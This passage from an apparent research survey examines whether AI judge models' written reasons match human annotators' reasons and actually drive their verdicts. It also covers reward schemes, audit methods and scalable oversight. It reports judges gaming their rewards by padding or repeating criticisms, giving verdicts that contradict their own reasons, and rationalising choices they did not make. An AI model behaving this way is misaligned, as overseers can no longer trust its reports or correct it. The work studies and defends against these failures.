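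Researchers could check this by editing the answers in the advertising example. They could add the name "Tips" to A's ads and shorten them to fit the limit, then ask o3-mini and o3 to compare the answers again. In a separate test, they could leave A unchanged and remove B's headings and emojis. If o3's preference for B weakened only after the edit to A, and o3-mini's only after the edit to B, each model's stated reasons would fairly indicate what its verdict depended on. If both models responded to the same edit, the gap between 0 out of 4 and 3 out of 4 would reflect how well they explain their choices more than how they make them. None of the three studies tested its models this way.

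## Rewarding judge models for matching human reasons

The three groups that measured how well judge models recover the annotators' reasons also used their measures as training rewards. During training, a judge model writes several assessments of the same two answers, each assessment receives a reward, and those with higher rewards become more likely. In outcome-only training, the reward is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so an assessment that finds the decisive mistake receives no more than a lucky guess.

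### Three rewards

Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by average precision, a score that comes from research on search engines. It rises with the number of human reasons that the judge's list contains, and it is higher when those reasons come near the top:

average precision = (1 / number of human reasons) · Σ (share of the judge's first k reasons that match)

The sum runs over the positions k where the judge's reason matches a human one. Take the annotators' three comments on the Moon pair again: B's mistake about the shadow, its failure to mention the orbit, and A's slight wordiness. Suppose the judge prefers A and lists four reasons:

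1. B is wrong about the shadow (match)
2. A is more detailed
3. B never mentions the orbit (match)
4. A is better organised

The first reason matches, so precision at position 1 is 1. Two of the first three match, so precision at position 3 is 2/3. Average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.56. If the judge had put the two matching reasons last, at positions 3 and 4, average precision would be (1/3 + 2/4) / 3, or 0.28.

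R-Align, a method from Lai and colleagues, gives an assessment a reward of 1 if its verdict is right and it names what decided the comparison, and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, compares each assessment with a reference explanation that Gemini 3 Pro wrote. Only the HelpSteer3 part of the training data comes with human comments. For the rest, which is the majority, Gemini 3 Pro was given only which answer had won and generated the reasons itself, so R-Align is only partly a test of training on human reasons.

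In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and a bonus λ (at most 1) if its core arguments match the annotators' with an F1 above 0.5. The table shows the three rewards for the Moon pair.

| The judge's assessment | Average precision × verdict | R-Align | Verdict plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, with the four reasons above | 0.56 | 1 | 1 + λ |
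| Prefers A, only because it is more detailed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prefers B, but notes its mistake about the shadow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus scheme is the only one that still pays for a right verdict with the wrong reasons.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs for the bonus scheme had human comments. To extend the bonus to the others, the researchers trained a predictor, a copy of the judge model with a final layer that outputs a single number. They used the commented pairs to train it to predict an assessment's reward from the question, both answers and the assessment itself. A predictor frozen at the start grew less accurate as the judge's writing changed during training, so they kept updating it. In a smaller experiment, they gave the bonus only on pairs with human comments, and the judge did worse than with no bonus. They attribute this to conflicting signals, because equally good assessments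 received different rewards depending on which dataset a pair came from.

### What happens to the reasons when only the verdict counts

Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen3 model identically except for the reward. Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.251 to 0.211, while the combined reward raised it to 0.372. DeepSeek R1 did the matching for these figures and a different model did it during training, so the judge did not just learn to write reasons that one particular matcher would accept. The two copies earned almost identical verdict rewards during training, so the judge could evidently learn to pick the right answer equally well whether or not its reasons improved.

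Outcome-only training also changed the kind of reasons the judge wrote. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 17.8% of its reasons before training to 62.0% after. Vague complaints that don't locate the problem, such as "the code has a logical error", also became more common. One test question was about how to stop futurize, a tool that converts old Python code, from adding certain lines. The annotators had noted that answer A recommends the wrong option. After outcome-only training, the judge praised A for using the correct option. The judge trained with the combined reward pointed out that both answers rely on bad options.

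Lai and colleagues saw a similar decline in their larger model, which has 14 billion parameters.

| Judge model | Training | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | outcome-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | verdict and reason | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% |
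| Qwen3-8B | none | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | outcome-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | verdict and reason | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% |

Outcome-only training barely changed the smaller model's reasons, so the decline in the larger model's reasons is not inevitable. The decline also doesn't show that the larger model started deciding on worse grounds. Its verdicts became slightly more accurate, and it may still detect faults that it no longer writes down. Wang and colleagues suggest that their model often picks the winner first and then praises it. This is possible, but they measured only what the model wrote.

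With the combined reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons. This drop is less impressive than it looks because the lists of human reasons contain only faults, so praise could rarely match one and training discouraged it. The rise to 62.0% is better evidence because the outcome-only reward neither favored nor penalized praise.

The improvement in matching human reasons also transferred poorly to the creative-writing pairs, which other annotators had compared. Outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency from the untrained model's 0.239 to 0.168. The combined reward raised it to 0.253, a gain of 1.4 points compared with 12.1 on HelpSteer3, so here it mostly prevented a decline. Much of the HelpSteer3 gain may come from learning what that dataset's annotators tend to complain about.

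### How the judges exploited the rewards

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone, and the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. They mention this only in a short note, without figures, but it shows that training can improve a judge's reasons without tying its verdict to them.

The bonus was first based on recall, the share of the annotators' arguments that the judge also makes. The judge learned to write far too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its benchmark scores fell. Switching to F1 helped because F1 also depends on precision, which unmatched criticisms lower. In longer runs, however, the judge began repeating the same criticism. Its assessments grew very long, its bonus rose and its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that compares the arguments to check for repetition first.

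Average precision has a similar weakness, because adding a reason to the end of the list can raise the score but can't lower it. In the Moon example, the judge could add "A is wordy" as a fifth reason and raise its score from 0.56 to 0.76. A fifth reason that matched nothing would leave the score at 0.56. Wang and colleagues limited the list to about five reasons when they tested models, but not during training. They don't report that lists grew longer, and padding can't explain gains on a test with a fixed number of reasons, but longer training runs might well lead to padding.

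### Do better reasons come with better verdicts?

In the original experiments, Wang and colleagues tested judge models on two benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a judge detects subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench has hard questions about knowledge and reasoning. Training with the combined reward instead of the outcome-only reward raised the average score from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came on JudgeBench.

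The bonus scheme had a smaller effect. Its 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus. (The paper prints 64.8%, but the seven scores don't average to that.)

All three groups then used their judges to train policies.

| Experiment | Policy before training | With outcome-only judge | With reason-trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
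| Wang and colleagues, Arena Hard creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, Arena Hard difficult prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge, average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge, average of eight benchmarks | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The creative-writing difference is well outside the margin of error, but the difference on difficult prompts is not. Wang and colleagues think that creative requests often contain requirements a judge has to check, such as a word limit. They think a judge trained only on verdicts is less likely to penalize a policy for ignoring these requirements.

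Lai and colleagues also used the untrained Qwen3 models as judges. The policy averaged 58.1 with the untrained 8B judge and 59.1 with the untrained 14B one, so outcome-only training made the smaller judge slightly worse for this purpose and the larger one hardly better. The best policy, which used a reason-trained judge, improved over its starting point only on three tests of general conversation. It scored slightly lower than before training on mathematics, science, coding and precise instructions.

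In a head-to-head comparison of two policies on Arena Hard, the one trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of the time and the other won 39.4%, averaged over four evaluator models. The lead ranged from about 5 points with Qwen3-Max as the evaluator to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. The winning policy's answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its lead.

The same two judges also chose among programs that one model had written for each problem in HumanEval+, a set of coding problems graded by running tests. Without a judge, the model solved 77.1% of the problems. With eight programs to choose from, the bonus judge chose a correct one 86.0% of the time and the outcome-only judge 75.0%. This is some of the best evidence that training on reasons improved the verdicts, because the grading did not depend on the judgment of a person or another model.

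### A less favourable rerun

Li, Wang and colleagues tested two of these rewards against a new one of their own in *EnGRICH* (October 2026). Their method turns human comments into a list of points that a good assessment should cover, and trains a model to write such lists for pairs without comments. A second model marks whether the judge covered, missed or misstated each point, and the judge gets a higher reward for covering points correctly. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two judge models, and the Arena Hard score of a policy trained with the Gemma judge. The policy scored 15.2 before training.

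| Reward used to train the judge | Qwen3-4B judge | Gemma3-12B judge | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| Average precision × verdict | 65.9 | 66.6 | 18.9 |
| Verdict plus bonus | 66.3 | 67.2 | 19.7 |
| Li and colleagues' own reward | 69.2 | 70.3 | 21.4 |

Neither of the earlier rewards did noticeably better than rewarding the verdict alone. This weakens the case for them but doesn't settle it. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so they had little incentive to tune the alternatives, and they trained only a small set of added parameters in each model. The average-precision reward also needs human comments, so that judge learned from only 12,000 pairs, yet it came close to the verdict-only judge, which had 60,000.

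The method's reward also draws on human reasons, so the rerun doesn't show that such reasons are useless. But the method has advantages besides its reward. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, prepared the first lists of points, and when all of the judge's attempts at a pair are wrong, the judge sees the points and tries again. With those second attempts but without the reward for covering points, the Gemma judge averaged 68.2. About three quarters of the gain over verdict-only training therefore depended on rewarding the reasons.

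### The correlation of 0.947

Lai and colleagues argue that a judge's reasons predict its usefulness better than its verdicts do. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets the verdict right and also passes the check on its reasons. Across seven judges, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the policies trained with those judges, compared with 0.366 for plain accuracy.

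Six of the seven judges are the untrained, outcome-only and reason-trained versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The seventh is RRM-32B, from another group. Its verdicts were about as accurate as the others', but it had by far the lowest fidelity score, 30.6%. The policy trained with it got worse as training went on, even though its reward kept rising.

That one judge produces nearly all of the contrast. Without it, the published figures give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, and six related judges are far too few to tell those apart. The two reason-trained judges are also a problem, because their training rewarded them for passing the same kind of check that the fidelity score uses. If that training made them better judges for any reason, fidelity and policy performance would rise together.

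RRM-32B shows that a judge with good accuracy can still be bad for training a policy. Its poor reasons were a warning sign that didn't show up in its accuracy. But it differs from the Qwen3 judges in size and training, so we can't tell from this one failure whether the poor reasons, or whatever caused them, led to the decline.

### Imitating the annotators' reasons

Suppose a judge prefers A on the Moon question because A is longer, and has separately learned that annotators like to see factual errors listed. It writes that B is wrong about the Earth's shadow, chooses A and earns a high reward from any of the three schemes, because the reward depends on the written reasons and the verdict but not on whether one led to the other. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues more generally that a plausible rationale is evidence of skill at generating rationales,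 not of what produced a decision. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which language models relied on hidden cues to reach their answers but did not mention them in their written reasoning.

Imitation is a natural worry partly because Wang and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to predict which answer human experts will favour. The judge writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons can influence the verdict. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons alone, the judge contradicted the reasons it had written. Adding the verdict to the reward discourages contradictions that lead to a wrong verdict, but it doesn't stop the judge from reaching the right verdict without relying on its stated reasons.

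The reason-trained judges picked better answers than before, including programs that passed more tests, and the policies trained with them improved. A judge that had only learned to write better reasons would still pick the same answers, so the training must have changed something about how the judges decide. This is a good reply to the claim that the new reasons are pure decoration, although Li and colleagues' rerun makes the improvement itself less certain.

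The improvement in verdicts is weaker evidence against the claim that the verdict rests on something other than the listed reasons. Practice at finding faults could make a judge more sensitive to quality in general, even if the faults it lists don't decide its verdict. A graded reward also gives the judge more to learn from. Wang and colleagues sample eight assessments of each pair and compare their rewards with the group's average. If all eight reach the right verdict, the judge learns nothing from that pair under outcome-only training, while the combined reward still differs between assessments. As a control, researchers could reward a judge for listing real but minor faults in the same answers instead of the annotators' reasons. If its verdicts improved just as much, the content of the annotators' reasons would not explain the gain.

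Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, provide evidence that judges can come to match human reasons better without imitating them. They train judges without showing them any human reasons. Their method scores each assessment on whether its claims are true, cover the important differences between the answers, and support the verdict. When several assessments of a pair all reach the right verdict, the judge learns to prefer the best-supported one. The average precision of its reasons, measured against the HelpSteer3 annotators' lists, rose from 0.206 to 0.262, presumably because the judge had become better at finding faults.

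Sun and colleagues also edited about 1,000 pairs so that an important fault in one answer changed, and checked whether the judge's reasons changed accordingly. For a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, their training raised the share of pairs where the reasons did so from 64.5% to 88.9%. This shows that the reasons depend on what the answers contain, but not that the verdict depends on the reasons. They acknowledge that their tests can't establish how the judge decides.

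Another of their tests, which comes closer, swapped the order of the two answers and checked whether each judge still chose the same one. No annotator would give the order as a reason for preferring an answer. Lai and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge, trained to be right for the right reasons, kept its choice for 72.2% of HelpSteer3 pairs, compared with 67.9% for the untrained Qwen3-8B. Some of the pairs where it switched were probably so close that any small change could have altered the verdict. Even so, the order had nearly as much influence after training on reasons as before. Sun and colleagues' own judge, built on the same Qwen3-8B, kept its choice for 81.4% of pairs, although neither judge had been trained on swapped answers.

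## Comparing the checks, and how far human reasons can serve as the standard

After training, a judge model can match the annotators' reasons more closely and still change its verdict on more than a quarter of pairs when the two answers swap places. Both results can hold because the checks test for different mismatches. Each kind of check can also indicate a mismatch that isn't there (a false alarm) or fail to detect a real one (a miss).

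Some checks skip the model's stated reasons and compare the written reason directly with the actual basis. The table marks these checks as "both" because they cover the agreement gap and the faithfulness gap at once.

| Check | Gap | Access needed | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rationales | both | training data and the compute to retrain | the labels had already taught the model what the reasons would add | real reasons beat shuffled ones only because they fit the topic |
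| Conflict tests | both | verdicts, and items where the reason and the cue disagree | the model can't recognise the fault, so it errs without using the cue | the model uses a cue that nobody tested |
| Edits to the input | faithfulness, if the edit targets a stated reason; otherwise both | verdicts, preferably with scores, and reliable edits | a second good reason keeps the verdict in place | the verdict changes because of a side effect of the edit |
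| Attribution | both | many runs of the model, or its internal values | the model uses an equally good word that the annotator didn't highlight | training has moved the attribution scores but not the basis of the verdict |
| Matching of stated reasons | agreement | written reasons from annotators and model | the model gives a valid reason that no annotator listed | the model has learned to write what annotators write |
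| Memorisation analysis | neither directly; it finds choices that the model's general rules don't predict | many copies trained on different subsets | people's choices were unpredictable to begin with | a misleading rule fits nearly every pair, leaving few exceptions to memorise |
| Training a policy against the model | both | the model's scores and a policy to train | the policy is too weak to improve, whatever the reward | training ends before the policy finds the weakness |

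A team that can only send text to a model and read its answers can still run conflict tests, edit inputs and match reasons. Memorisation analysis is the most demanding check. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 copies of their model for it.

One check can reveal what another misses. A test with planted punctuation showed that the content of human highlights could matter, although random words had often worked as well as the highlights on ordinary film reviews. Training a policy exposed a weakness in a Qwen process reward model that rewording the solutions had not revealed.

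Kamp and colleagues point out that deleting all but the highlighted words often leaves an ungrammatical fragment, which can make a model behave irregularly. In checks that delete words, a change in confidence may therefore come from the broken text rather than the missing evidence. Masking the other words instead of deleting them gave similar scores, so masking doesn't obviously help.

### Removing the fault that a judge cites

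Edits can test a stated reason directly. Suppose a judge prefers answer A on the Moon question and writes that B is wrong about the Earth's shadow. The test has three steps:

1. Correct the sentence about the shadow in B, leave everything else alone, and ask for a new verdict.
2. Restore B, cut A to 90 words without making it less correct, and ask again. The judge didn't cite length, so this edit shouldn't matter.
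3. Restore A, reword a harmless sentence, and ask again. Repeated over many pairs, this shows how often verdicts change for no good reason.

| | Verdict changes when A is shortened | Verdict survives when A is shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when B is corrected | the stated reason mattered, but so did length | the stated reason holds up |
| Verdict survives when B is corrected | length mattered and the stated reason may not have | something else decided, or several reasons were each enough |

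The bottom row is the hardest to interpret because A still contains twice as much detail once B is correct, so a careful judge might still prefer A. Scores or probabilities help because the judge's preference for A should weaken even if it doesn't reverse. Pairs with only one important difference help even more.

Recent studies each carry out part of this test, and *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) comes closest to step 1. It examines systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, one language model rewrote the patient's record so that the system's stated reasons no longer applied, and another discarded faulty rewrites. A system that had relied on those reasons should now accept the patient. The best of six set-ups did so in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. Prompting one system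 to list what would have to change raised its rate only from 48.9% to 57.7%.

A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the rewrites valid. Even if every changed verdict came from a valid rewrite, the best rate would rise only to about 81%. Some of the remaining patients may have been ineligible for another reason that the system never mentioned. Its stated reasons for those patients would then be incomplete, which is a smaller fault than being irrelevant.

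Legal verdicts show a similar pattern. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case and replaced the statute or precedent with an unrelated one. When seven open models had to justify a verdict by naming the governing authority, they named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. But replacing that authority changed the verdict in only 0% to 21.7% of cases on the CaseHOLD benchmark, and in 30.0% to 76.7% on two sets of court decisions. The method needs open weights because it reads the verdict from the models' internal states. An unchanged verdict isn't always a bad sign, because the facts alone can make an outcome clear.

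Neither study compares two answers, as a judge model does. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) comes closer to this. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy a given criterion and one meant to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged each separately. Over 493 pairs, the verdict changed in the intended direction 37.7% of the time, changed in the opposite direction 17.8% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. If random changes go either way equally often, about 18 of the 37.7 percentage points may be noise, leaving about 20 that reflect the criterion. Both models are small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current judges.

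### Why one number isn't enough

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge keeps its verdict when it should and how often it changes its verdict when it should, and never reports the second rate without the first. A judge could score perfectly on the first measure by always giving the same verdict, or on the second by changing its verdict after any edit.

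Chen and colleagues' judges assess whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims made them broader ("in all basins" for "in this basin") or more confident, for example by deleting "may". Others changed only format, word order or tone. Three annotators, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether the edit changed how much the claim asserted, so no model set the standard. The annotators disagreed so often about added explanatory phrases that the researchers dropped two types of edit they had expected to be harmless.

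Seven judge models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed it after 56.1%. The judges changed their verdict 44.5% of the time when an edit strengthened a quantifier, such as replacing "some" with "all", and 21.0% of the time when it deleted a hedge. The exact rates depend on how Chen and colleagues converted the judges' graded scores into verdicts. They used a cut-off strict enough that harmless edits rarely changed the verdict, so a small edit could have shifted a judge's score without changing its verdict.

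Edits also need checking for side effects. In He and colleagues' experiments on scalar reward models, two language models rated the edits above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only the intended quality. One edit, meant to test whether a reward model favours direct answers, added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a muddled answer about flying cattle, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also made the answer more clearly correct, so the rise could reflect accuracy as much as directness.

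*Faithful or Fabricated?* tested how features that a judge doesn't cite (step 2) affect its verdicts, using five small judge models on pairs of summaries. Padding one summary with redundant text shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Telling the judges to first reason through criteria such as accuracy and fluency increased the shift to 9 to 14 points. Making them write down and quote their evidence before scoring reduced it to 2 points or less, though part of that improvement may come from caution, because judges using this procedure declared more ties. The paper reports no confidence intervals. A judge that ignores length can still misdescribe what it did use, and the paper treats resistance to such cues as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy explanation.

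None of these studies applies all three steps to the same judge's stated reasons. The judges trained on human reasons would be the obvious ones to test first, because there is clearer evidence that their stated reasons improved than that the actual basis for their judgments did.

### A worked audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team suspects that its reward model favours long answers. The team writes 100 conflict items, each pairing a short correct answer with a long one that contains a mistake. The model picks the long answer in 38 of them.

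On some of the 38 items, the model may have picked the long answer because it failed to spot the mistake, not because length misled it. To separate these effects, the team trains a second copy on the same number of pairs, chosen so that the longer answer wins half the time and length doesn't help predict the winner. This copy picks the long answer on 12 items, so the team attributes the remaining 38 − 12 = 26 items to the length cue.

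With only 100 items, the estimate is rough. Treating the two results as separate samples gives

standard error = √( 0.38 · 0.62 / 100 + 0.12 · 0.88 / 100 ) ≈ 0.058

and a 95% interval of about 15 to 37 points. Both models judged the same items, though, so the team can use the overlap. Suppose 29 items fooled only the first model, 3 fooled only the second, and 9 fooled both. Then

standard error = √( 29 + 3 − 26² / 100 ) / 100 ≈ 0.050

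and the interval narrows slightly, to between 16 and 36.

Neither interval accounts for random variation between training runs. If the team trained each version three times and got 31, 38 and 45 for one and 10, 12 and 14 for the other, the averages would still be 38 and 12. But the variation between runs alone would give an interval of about 10 to 42 points for the difference. In that case, more training runs would improve the estimate more than extra items would.

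The 26 points include only additional mistakes. Length may have determined the model's answer on more items than that, because the model would have been wrong on some of them anyway. If the model goes by length on a random share s of the items and always errs on those, and errs on 12% of the rest, then s + 0.12 · (1 − s) = 0.38, so s is about 30%.

The subtraction also assumes that the two copies differ only in what they learned about length. If the balanced pairs cover easier topics, or contain fewer factual errors to learn from, the second copy's 12 mistakes are the wrong baseline.

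A conflict test needs only 40 items to detect a 26-point effect, but nearly 400 to distinguish a 5-point effect (17 mistakes against 12, for example) from zero. A small test that finds no effect therefore rules out only a large one.

### What to do first when labelling time is short

Several useful checks need no new labels, so it makes sense to start with them and use the results to decide where people should spend their time.

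1. See how well a simple rule predicts the existing labels. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 55% to 67% of the choices in four public sets of paired answers. One of those sets, RewardBench, was supposed to control for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones. Choosing the shorter answer was then right 59.7% of the time, so the cue had merely changed direction.
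2. Swap the order of the answers, reformat them and reword them. This measures how unstable the verdicts are before anyone interprets a changed verdict as meaningful.
3. Write about 100 conflict items for the strongest cue from step 1. This is the best use of the first hours of human work, because each item bears directly on whether the model follows the reason or the cue.
4. For a judge that gives reasons, remove the faults it cites and edit features it doesn't cite. A language model can make the edits, but people should check a sample, including edits that left the verdict unchanged.
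5. Have several annotators explain the same pairs, and measure how well they match each other before scoring a model against them. The model that does the matching needs a check too. When GPT-4o-mini compared core arguments, it agreed with only 36 of the 49 hand labels in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*.
6. Retrain with control rationales if the team still has to decide whether collecting more reasons is worth the money.

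If developers plan to train a policy against the model, they should also do a short trial run and read the highest-scoring outputs. This takes little labelling and can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to cover in a conflict test.

### Was the written reason the annotator's own?

These checks all treat the annotator's written reason as the standard. Psychologists have long known that people can be wrong about why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises the two best-known experiments. In the first, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. In the second, from 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between photographs of faces, then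 secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made, an effect called choice blindness.

Wu ran a similar experiment on preference labelling for AI. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of the comparisons, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the answer they had rejected, presented as the one they had chosen. People objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

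The remaining 91% probably overstates how little people noticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications still described the original choice. The pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time. The page also showed only one answer, and an annotator who can see both while writing has a better chance of getting the reason right.

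Real labelling projects don't swap answers, so the experiment can't show how often annotators misreport their reasons. It does show that a fluent, specific justification is weak evidence that the writer had that reason. In Wu's set-up, the justification would be wrong even though the recorded choice was correct.

Judge models can make the same kind of mistake. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine corrected the false claim nearly every time, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 1.5% of cases when it could still see its earlier explanation, and in 51.7% when it could see only its choice. An explanation written after a verdict should therefore be treated with the same suspicion whether a model or a person wrote it.

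Annotators may sometimes have no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many annotators make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from two datasets reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency can't account for all of the reversals.

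### When annotators highlight different words

Annotators can also have real reasons that differ. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, a study of hate speech from May 2026, used one English and one Portuguese dataset. They report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the English posts, which Eilertsen and colleagues had used, alpha was 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the highlighted words. The annotators therefore disagreed about words roughly half as much as they would have by chance. For the Portuguese comments, which two experts labelled, alpha was 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the words.

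Researchers have to combine these highlights before training or scoring a model. They can, for example, keep the words that a majority marked, keep every word that anyone marked (the union), or weight each word by how many annotators chose it. Muscato and colleagues retrained Eilertsen and colleagues' method on different versions of the combined highlights. On the Portuguese comments, the method's overlap with human highlights was 0.716 with the majority version, 0.321 with the union, and 0.105 with one weighted version. Its F1 score on the labels stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 throughout.

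Much of the drop to an overlap of 0.105 comes from the measure, which turns graded attention into a yes or no for each word, so the low score does not by itself show that the model ignores human reasons. A measure that uses the ranking of the words gave 0.831, 0.763 and 0.663 for the same three models. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer versions generally do better, but the majority version matched human highlights best on the Portuguese data. They used one random seed, so the small differences in their results may not hold with other seeds.

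### Reading a low match

Each of these weaknesses offers a different explanation when a model's reasons don't match the annotators'.

| Weakness in the human reasons | What a low match may mean | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator misreported what decided the choice | the model may have learned the real basis | edit the answers and see whether new annotators choose differently |
| The annotator had no settled preference | there was little to learn from that pair | ask the same annotator again later |
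| Annotators had different reasons | the model may agree with some of them | score each annotator against the others in the same way |
| The annotator left out valid reasons | the model may have found some of those | ask annotators whether the model's reasons are true and important |

The first row is the most troubling case. Suppose annotators favour longer answers but explain their choices by accuracy. A reward model that relies on length has then copied their behaviour, so it will predict their choices well but match their written reasons poorly. More labels of the same kind will not make it more accurate about the Moon.

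The case in the second row can also produce an unlisted cue. Wu trained reward models after reversing some of the labels at random. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. Noisy preferences seem to make a model rely more on whatever easy pattern remains, even if no annotator cared about it.

These weaknesses also matter when a model's reasons closely match human ones, because people may give the same few respectable reasons whatever drove their choices, and a model can easily imitate those reasons.

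Human reasons are a better standard when researchers treat them as claims about the answers instead of reports on the annotator's mind. For example, "B is wrong about the Earth's shadow" is true and counts against B, whether or not it was the first thing the annotator noticed, and other people can check it. This claim is a good basis for a model's judgment, even if the annotator chose A for its length.

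Researchers can go further and plant the flaw themselves, so that the reference doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a decision. *Tampered ML* (2026) does this with descriptions of machine-learning experiments. A judge model gets credit for finding the planted flaw only if it names the altered part of the design, the direction of the change and why the change is harmful. A different but plausible criticism goes into a separate category, so that not every unlisted reason is treated as a mistake.

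Planting works for factual errors and flawed designs, but not for preferences such as a warm tone over a brisk one, where nobody can plant the correct reason. The best available standard for such preferences is the range of reasons that several people give. A model should be judged by whether its reasons fall within that range as often as another annotator's would.

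## What the mismatch means for supervising capable systems

Comparing a model's reasons with those of several annotators works only if the annotators can judge the answers. Anyone can look up why the Moon has phases, but few people could tell whether a very long proof is sound or whether a large program has a hidden security flaw, and on some tasks nobody can judge the answers. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on such tasks.

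The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which described a milder problem. Some goals are too laborious to check every time, such as whether a user would still be happy with a robot's cleaning after a close inspection. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), human evaluation now takes more work as models reason at greater length, and when tasks approach expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

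Yang and colleagues sort training methods into five levels. At the first, people judge each output. At the second, a reward model or some other reusable check, built from human judgments, does it for them. The third uses rewards that need no human evaluation, the fourth uses tasks that models generate for themselves, and the fifth is an idealised loop in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. Most of the reward models and judges in the earlier experiments belong on the second level. A mismatch matters a great deal there because people no longer look at most of the outputs, which are judged instead by the model's version of people's reasons.

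### Where human reasons come in

| Plan | What people supply | What a mismatch could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Step supervision | marks on the steps they can follow | the model accepts steps because of some feature that usually went with good marks |
| Trained critics | descriptions of faults | the critic writes convincing complaints about faults that aren't there |
| Debate | a verdict on which side argued better | the judge rewards confidence, so the debaters learn to be confident |
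| Judges taught from expert justifications | experts' reasons for preferring an answer | the judge writes what an expert would write but decides on other grounds |

PRM800K is the standard example of step supervision, and OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) is an example of a trained critic. To train CriticGPT, people inserted bugs into programs and described each bug as if they had just found it. CriticGPT learned to write reviews that caught more such bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist.

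Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Khan and colleagues tested a version in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. People who read a debate chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no arguments. This is encouraging for human judges, but during training a model would have to stand in for them, and it might have learned something other than what made them judge well.

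### How selection magnifies a checker's mistakes

Suppose a model writes many answers to a question, a checker passes or fails each one, and the user gets one of the answers that passed. Let p be the share of answers that are right, and let a be the share of wrong answers that pass. For now, assume every right answer passes.

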